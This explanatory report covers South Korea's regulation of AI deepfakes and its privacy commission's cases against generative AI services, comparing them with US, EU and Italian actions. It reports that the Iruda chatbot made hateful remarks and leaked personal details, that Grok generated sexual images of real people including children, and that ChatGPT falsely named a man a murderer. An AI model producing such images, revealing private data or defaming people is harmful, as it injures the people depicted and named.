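In the United States, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including AI-made ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty.

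The EU again splits the matter across several laws. As with election deepfakes, the Digital Services Act sets platforms no fixed deadline for removing content. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and publicly sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. A new ban in the AI Act covers the systems that generate such images.

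| Sexual deepfake of an adult | Korea | TAKE IT DOWN Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making it without sharing it | Crime | Not covered | Member states decide |
| Viewing or keeping it | Crime | Not covered | Member states decide |
| Platform's deadline after a report | Without delay | 48 hours | Timely, no fixed limit |

Korea punishes more people, but the American deadline is easier for a victim to use. In the United States, a student who finds a fake nude of herself on a social network can complain to the commission if the image is still up after 48 hours. Korea's "without delay" rule leaves room for argument about when a platform is late, though it sounds stricter. But the American law sets no specific penalty for false requests and gives the person who posted the image no right to a counter-notice, so a platform with two days to decide may remove lawful pictures too.

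### How officials have content removed

Under the Telecommunications Business Act, Korean platforms must themselves act on sexual deepfakes once they learn of them. Larger services must also check uploads against a database of known illegal material. These duties apply to publicly available content but not to private chats, where the Telegram users had gone.

For other illegal content, and for platforms that do not act, a victim can turn to the content review body. This is the Korea Media Communications Standards Commission, which replaced the Korea Communications Standards Commission in October 2025. Take a sexual deepfake on a foreign website:

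1. The victim, a support centre or the police report the address.
2. Members of the review body decide whether the content is illegal. For digital sex crimes they can vote electronically at any hour and aim to finish within 24 hours.
3. The body asks the website to delete the page. If the site is abroad and does not respond, it asks Korean internet providers to block access.
4. If a provider ignores the request, the media commission can order it to act for certain kinds of illegal content. Disobeying that order is a crime.

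The third step, blocking, often fails. A block hides the page from most people in Korea, but the page stays online, and anyone can still open it with a VPN, which routes traffic through another country. Internet providers also cannot block one Telegram room without blocking the whole app. Telegram began to cooperate only in September 2024, when it removed 25 items at the review body's request and set up a direct line with that body.

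Vacancies have also caused delays. During 2025 the review body lost so many members that it could not hold its regular meetings, and the reorganisation in October did not immediately fill the seats. The President appoints all nine members, some on the Assembly's nomination, so a political dispute over appointments can leave victims of fraud or defamation waiting.

The same appointments make its decisions contested. No court approves its requests in advance, and internet providers nearly always comply, even though these are called requests. The Constitutional Court upheld the system in 2012. Most people would accept the system for sexual deepfakes, which are plainly illegal and do more harm each hour they stay online. It is much harder to accept for political speech, as the blocking of the fake Yoon "confession" in 2024 showed. The government has left the first decision on false information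 under the amended Network Act to the platforms.

The Network Act also lets people who say a post defames them or invades their privacy ask the platform to remove it. If the platform cannot tell who is right, it can hide the post for up to 30 days. This helps victims of deepfakes, but a clinic can also use it to get an honest negative review hidden.

변 reports that the Assembly's research service favours a separate law because it doubts that a private body such as KISO can keep judging posts one by one. Others fear that yet another statute would add to the confusion. The media commission is working on an AI user protection law that would also cover AI outside the high-impact category. It planned to collect views on the main issues in late November or early December 2026, according to ZDNet Korea.

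## How the privacy regulator has acted against generative AI services

South Korea's privacy commission first fined a chatbot company in 2021, almost five years before the AI Basic Act took effect. The commission enforces the Personal Information Protection Act, which covers organisations that handle information about identifiable living people in the course of their work. The same rules apply to both a developer that trains a model on private messages and a shop that keeps a customer list.

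The regulator has been able to impose sanctions under this older law partly because the science ministry's suspension of fines does not apply to it. The law also avoids many of the disputes over who counts as an AI business operator, because its duties fall on the organisation that decides how to use the data. A bank that screens loan applicants with its own software has these duties whether or not it "provides" AI to anyone.

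### Orders, fines and recommendations

The commission can demand documents, inspect a company, and order it to stop using data or delete it. It can also impose fixed fines for procedural breaches, such as reporting a leak late, and much larger surcharges, based on turnover, for serious breaches. It can impose these penalties without waiting for the company to ignore an order.

*South Korea Sets AI Standard*, a 2025 commentary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, puts the maximum surcharge for inadequate security at 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. An amendment in force since 11 September 2026 raised the limit to 10 per cent for repeated or serious violations, according to 박's *과징금 세지고 CEO 책임 커진다…11일 개인정보보호법 새 체계 가동* (2026). A company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won could therefore be surcharged up to 100 billion won (about $66 million), while the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act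 is 30 million won.

The commission's penalties against generative AI services have been tiny compared with the large surcharges it has imposed in other cases. It fined the telecoms company KT 53.979 billion won for data breaches (PIPC, 2026), and its *What's New* page lists a record 624.681 billion won for the online retailer Coupang.

With AI services, the privacy regulator has relied more on preliminary inspections, which it can start without evidence of a violation. At the end of an inspection, it recommends changes. If the company accepts them within ten days, the recommendation counts as a corrective order, and the company must report on what it has done (Radio Free Asia, *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). This process is quicker than a contested case, but it often ends without a penalty.

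### Iruda and the private messages behind it

Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, launched Iruda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, in December 2020. The company withdrew it about three weeks later, after it made hateful remarks about minorities and users noticed what looked like real names and addresses in its replies.

Scatter Lab had collected the training material through two older apps, where people uploaded their KakaoTalk conversations, for instance to learn whether someone was attracted to them. The company trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users, without removing or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. Iruda selected its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties.

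The apps' terms said that Scatter Lab could use the data to develop new services. In April 2021 the commission decided that accepting these terms was not valid consent, because people seeking relationship advice could not have expected their messages to become a chatbot's replies. It also found that the company had collected children's data without their parents' consent and had published conversation data containing personal details on the code-sharing site GitHub.

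The regulator ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $93,000 at the time), made up of a 55.5 million won surcharge and 47.8 million won in fines. The company relaunched its chatbot, Iruda, in October 2022 with a model that composed its own replies, and said it had pseudonymised the training data. In June 2025 a Seoul court also ordered it to pay some of the affected users between 100,000 and 400,000 won each.

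A chatbot trained on lawfully obtained data could have made the same hateful remarks without breaking this law.

### OpenAI's late report of a leak

The next sanction concerned a bug in ChatGPT. For about nine hours on 20 and 21 March 2023, it showed some paying customers other people's names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their cards. Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak* traces the bug to open-source caching software that OpenAI used to speed up the service. The leak affected 687 users in Korea.

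According to Digital Policy Alert, OpenAI did not report the leak to the Korean authorities within the 24-hour limit then in force. In July 2023 the commission fined the company 3.6 million won (about $3,000). It imposed no surcharge for the leak itself because it did not find that OpenAI had neglected normally expected precautions.

The commission also recommended that OpenAI prevent a repeat, comply with Korean privacy law and cooperate with future monitoring, according to Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI*. The fine was too small to influence a company of OpenAI's size. The monitoring recommendation probably mattered more, because the commission inspected OpenAI and five other large language model providers in the following months. In March 2024 it advised them to remove identity numbers from public training data more thoroughly and to tell users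 clearly when employees might read their conversations.

### DeepSeek stops new downloads for two months

The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in Korea in January 2025, and the commission soon began a preliminary inspection. On its advice, DeepSeek stopped new downloads in Korea from 15 February, Asia Business Daily reported. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

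In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States. What users typed went to one of them, Volcano, a cloud company in the same group as TikTok's owner ByteDance. The commission objected to how DeepSeek made the transfers, not to the transfers themselves. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad but that "DeepSeek failed to inform users or obtain permission", as quoted in Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*.

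DeepSeek also gave users no way to keep their conversations out of AI training, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*. It claimed not to collect data from children under 14 but never checked users' ages, and its privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English.

The commission imposed no fine but recommended that DeepSeek delete the text it had sent to Volcano, appoint a representative in Korea and improve its security. On 28 April DeepSeek published a Korean privacy policy and reopened downloads, though it had accepted the recommendations only in part, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. GRC Report's *PIPC Calls for Changes to DeepSeek's Privacy Practices* lists an opt-out from training, age checks and an end to the transfers to Volcano among the changes.

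Losing new South Korean customers for more than two months gave DeepSeek a stronger incentive to comply than the fine gave OpenAI. But this approach depends on the company's cooperation. In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's privacy authority that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

The commission's most drastic sanction so far came in a case about predictive rather than generative AI. Kakao Pay had sent data on 40 million people to the Chinese payment company Alipay, which used it to build a score for Apple that estimated whether customers would have enough money to pay. According to *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, an opinion piece published by the IAPP and written by the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, the commission imposed 8.3 billion won in fines in January 2025 and ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model. A similar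 order against a large language model would cost its developer far more than most fines, but no Korean example is known.

### The open question of Grok's images

In January 2026 the commission began a preliminary review of sexual images that Grok made from photographs of real people, including children, according to The Korea Times' *Korea moves to investigate Grok over sexually exploitative deepfake images* (2026). Digital Watch's *Grok faces regulatory scrutiny in South Korea over explicit AI content* says such images can count as unlawful handling of personal data if the person in them is identifiable.

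This theory extends privacy law further than the earlier cases did. Scatter Lab, OpenAI and DeepSeek had all mishandled data they held about their own users. The women in Grok's pictures may never have used the service, and someone else uploaded their photos. xAI could argue that the user decided how to edit a photo and Grok only carried out the instruction. The commission could answer that xAI designed the editing function and processed the photos on its own systems. Privacy law is harder to apply to the person who typed the request if they acted privately, though the criminal law on sexual deepfakes can apply to them.

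X, the social network where Grok operates, said in mid-January that it had blocked Grok there from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. No privacy regulator had ruled by then. As of early December 2026, no Korean decision on Grok is known, and a preliminary review may end without one.

Other countries opened formal cases. Britain's privacy regulator announced investigations of X's European company and xAI on 3 February (ICO, 2026). Two weeks later, Ireland opened an inquiry into sexualised images of people in the EU (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Canada moved fastest, beginning its investigation on 15 January and publishing its findings on 11 June (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *PIPEDA Findings #2026-004*, 2026). One of the main questions in the Canadian investigation was whether X and xAI had valid consent to use people's personal information, a question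 the Korean commission would also have to consider.

### Unanswered emails and a new leak

On 9 September 2026 the commission made recommendations to five companies after checking how they handled privacy requests, News Tomato reported. Wrtn, a Korean writing service, had not replied to an enquiry about users' rights. DeepSeek had answered a Korean user in Chinese. OpenAI's local representative told callers to send an email, and nobody answered the emails.

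These lapses make people's legal rights useless in practice. OpenAI's representative looks much like the "paper representative" that Lee Seung-hun feared under the AI Basic Act. The commission imposed no fines on the five companies.

The commission's newest case involves Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude. According to iNews24, the company reported a leak on 31 October, and the commission opened a formal investigation on 10 November. Cathedral, a US security start-up, had entered Anthropic's internal systems through a flaw in outside business software. The leak exposed details of about 100 Korean business accounts, including names, email addresses and spending figures.

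The commission has not said whether Anthropic broke the law. As in OpenAI's case, the decision may depend on whether the company took the precautions one could expect. The higher surcharge limit probably makes little difference here, since it applies only to repeated or serious violations.

### When developers may train on public web pages

The commission's guides explain how it applies these rules to AI. The 2024 guide on public data, which Shin & Kim summarise, covers information that anyone can lawfully access, such as blogs, Wikipedia, published books, broadcasts and Common Crawl, a huge free archive of web pages. It does not cover private conversations or posts that only some people can see, so it would not cover the KakaoTalk messages used to train Iruda.

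A developer need not ask everyone whose name appears on a public page for consent. It can rely on its "legitimate interests" under Article 15 of the Act if it meets all of these conditions:

- It has a lawful and specific purpose, such as building a translation model.
- It needs the data for that purpose.
- Its interest clearly outweighs the rights of the people concerned, taking its safeguards into account.

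The last condition is the hardest to judge, because the developer does the weighing itself and knows almost nothing about the people in its data. A scraper may pick up a politician's speech along with a teenager's old forum post about an illness. Asia Business Daily's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development* reports that the 2025 guide on generative AI warns against indiscriminate scraping for this reason.

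Different rules apply to data from a company's own customers. According to Shin & Kim, a company can train on this data without a new legal basis if the training serves the purpose the data was collected for. A chatbot provider could plausibly use conversations to improve the same chatbot. To build an unrelated product, it has to show a reasonable connection to the original purpose, pseudonymise the data or find a separate legal basis, such as fresh consent.

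### From the first plan to the finished service

The 2025 guide divides the work into four stages. It is not binding, but the commission has written it around duties that are.

| Stage | What the guide advises | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the purpose | Define the intended users, likely misuse and technical limits | A legal basis for using personal data |
| Choosing how to build | Compare a commercial model, an open-weight model and an in-house one; assess privacy risks | A privacy impact assessment for certain public bodies |
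| Training | Respect "no scraping" notices, remove identity and card numbers, test whether the model reveals its training data | Security measures, with stricter limits on sensitive data and identity numbers |
| Running the service | Test before release, filter outputs, publish a policy on acceptable use | A privacy policy, and answers to people who exercise their rights |

A hospital that uses a commercial model to write patient letters might follow the guide by buying a business licence under which the provider neither keeps the letters nor trains on them. Choosing another arrangement is not in itself illegal. But if patients' data leaks, the commission can punish the hospital for inadequate security, and the hospital's failure to follow the guide may count as evidence against it.

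Following a non-binding guide cannot protect a company that has broken the Act, so Baker McKenzie overstates the guide's legal force when it writes that compliance gives companies a defence in an investigation. Min's advice in IAPP to treat the guidance as mandatory is safer, although he works for a company that sells privacy services.

Another binding change will relax the rules from 9 March 2027 by letting developers use personal data in its original form for AI with a public or social purpose, subject to safeguards that fit the project, according to ZDNet Korea. For example, a developer of software that detects phone scams might need real voices, which pseudonymising would distort. Under the draft decree of 23 November 2026, developers would have to name a responsible person and destroy the data once they no longer need it, Segye Ilbo reports. The commission would also review and approve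 projects, so the exception's reach will depend largely on how broadly the commission interprets a public purpose.

### How people can object

Suppose a woman in Daegu finds that a chatbot gives out her home address, which it learned from an old web page. She can ask the provider what data it holds about her and demand that it delete the data or stop using them. The provider generally has ten days to act or explain why it refuses. If it does neither, she can complain to the commission or ask a mediation committee for help.

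Deleting the address from a training file does not remove it from a model that has already learned it. Retraining a large model for one person would be very expensive, so a provider may instead filter the address out of the chatbot's answers, though a differently worded question may still reveal it. The guide accepts that some requests are technically difficult but says providers should explain the limits.

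A person whose address a chatbot repeats can object to future training more easily if the service has an opt-out like the one DeepSeek added. The right to challenge fully automated decisions does not help in this case, because repeating an address is not a decision about the person.

People seem to want such controls. Asia Business Daily's *Government Publishes 'Personal Information Protection Guide' to Address Users' Questions* cites a Korea Press Foundation survey in which 89 per cent of adults worried about generative AI infringing their privacy. The commission responded with a guide for users in May 2026. It had already added an appendix on generative AI to its advice on writing privacy policies.

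### Italy's fine and the court that annulled it

Italy acted more strictly against OpenAI after the same March 2023 leak. Its privacy authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. OpenAI restored the service after adding clearer notices, a question about users' age and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

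In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million. It decided that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with users, had failed to notify the authority of a data leak and had no proper age check. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026.

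The Italian case only weakly supports the view that developers need a stronger legal basis to train on public data. The Korean commission has avoided that dispute by accepting legitimate interests as a legal basis in advance and asking for safeguards. This gives developers more certainty but gives people whose data appear on the web less say. Korea's very small fine on OpenAI covered only the late report, so comparing it with Italy's €15 million fine exaggerates the difference between the two regulators.

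### American cases about promises and products

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

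US federal policy can also reverse quickly. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled the order, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

States have been more willing to sue. Kentucky sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI in January 2026 over harm to children. On 1 December, New Mexico sued Elon Musk and xAI over sexual images that Grok had made of real children and adults in the state. 송 (2026) reports in *뉴멕시코주, 83쪽 소장으로 머스크·xAI 제소…그록 성적 이미지 책임 묻는다* that the state makes six claims in its 83-page complaint and seeks $5,000 per violation plus the profits. If a court counted each image as a violation, the penalty for 1,000 images would be $5 million.

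Consumer law can cover a chatbot company's false promises even if the company has handled everyone's data properly. The Korean privacy commission cannot act on a false advertisement for a chatbot unless it also misleads people about their data. But a state using consumer law has to prove its case in court, and New Mexico filed its suit almost a year after the images appeared.

### False content about nobody in particular

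Privacy law works best when the evidence is inside a company, because the commission can demand material that no user could obtain, such as Scatter Lab's training data or DeepSeek's records of data transfers. The commission can also act before anyone proves a financial loss.

The privacy commission has almost no power over misinformation that does not involve an identifiable living person. The AI picture of a flooded Seoul subway station could cause panic, but it contains no personal data, and neither does an invented doctor who recommends diet pills or a fake newspaper page about the Gwangju uprising. The commission could act only if the developer had obtained the training data unlawfully, and even then its order would concern that data rather than the misinformation.

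Privacy law can also apply when a chatbot makes a false statement about a real person. In 2025 the European privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had described an innocent Norwegian man as the murderer of his own children. European law requires personal data to be accurate, and Korean law contains a similar principle and a right to correction. A provider can block a particular false answer, but it cannot easily guarantee that the model will not produce another. The person must also discover the false statement before asking for a correction, which is difficult when only someone else has seen the chatbot's answer.
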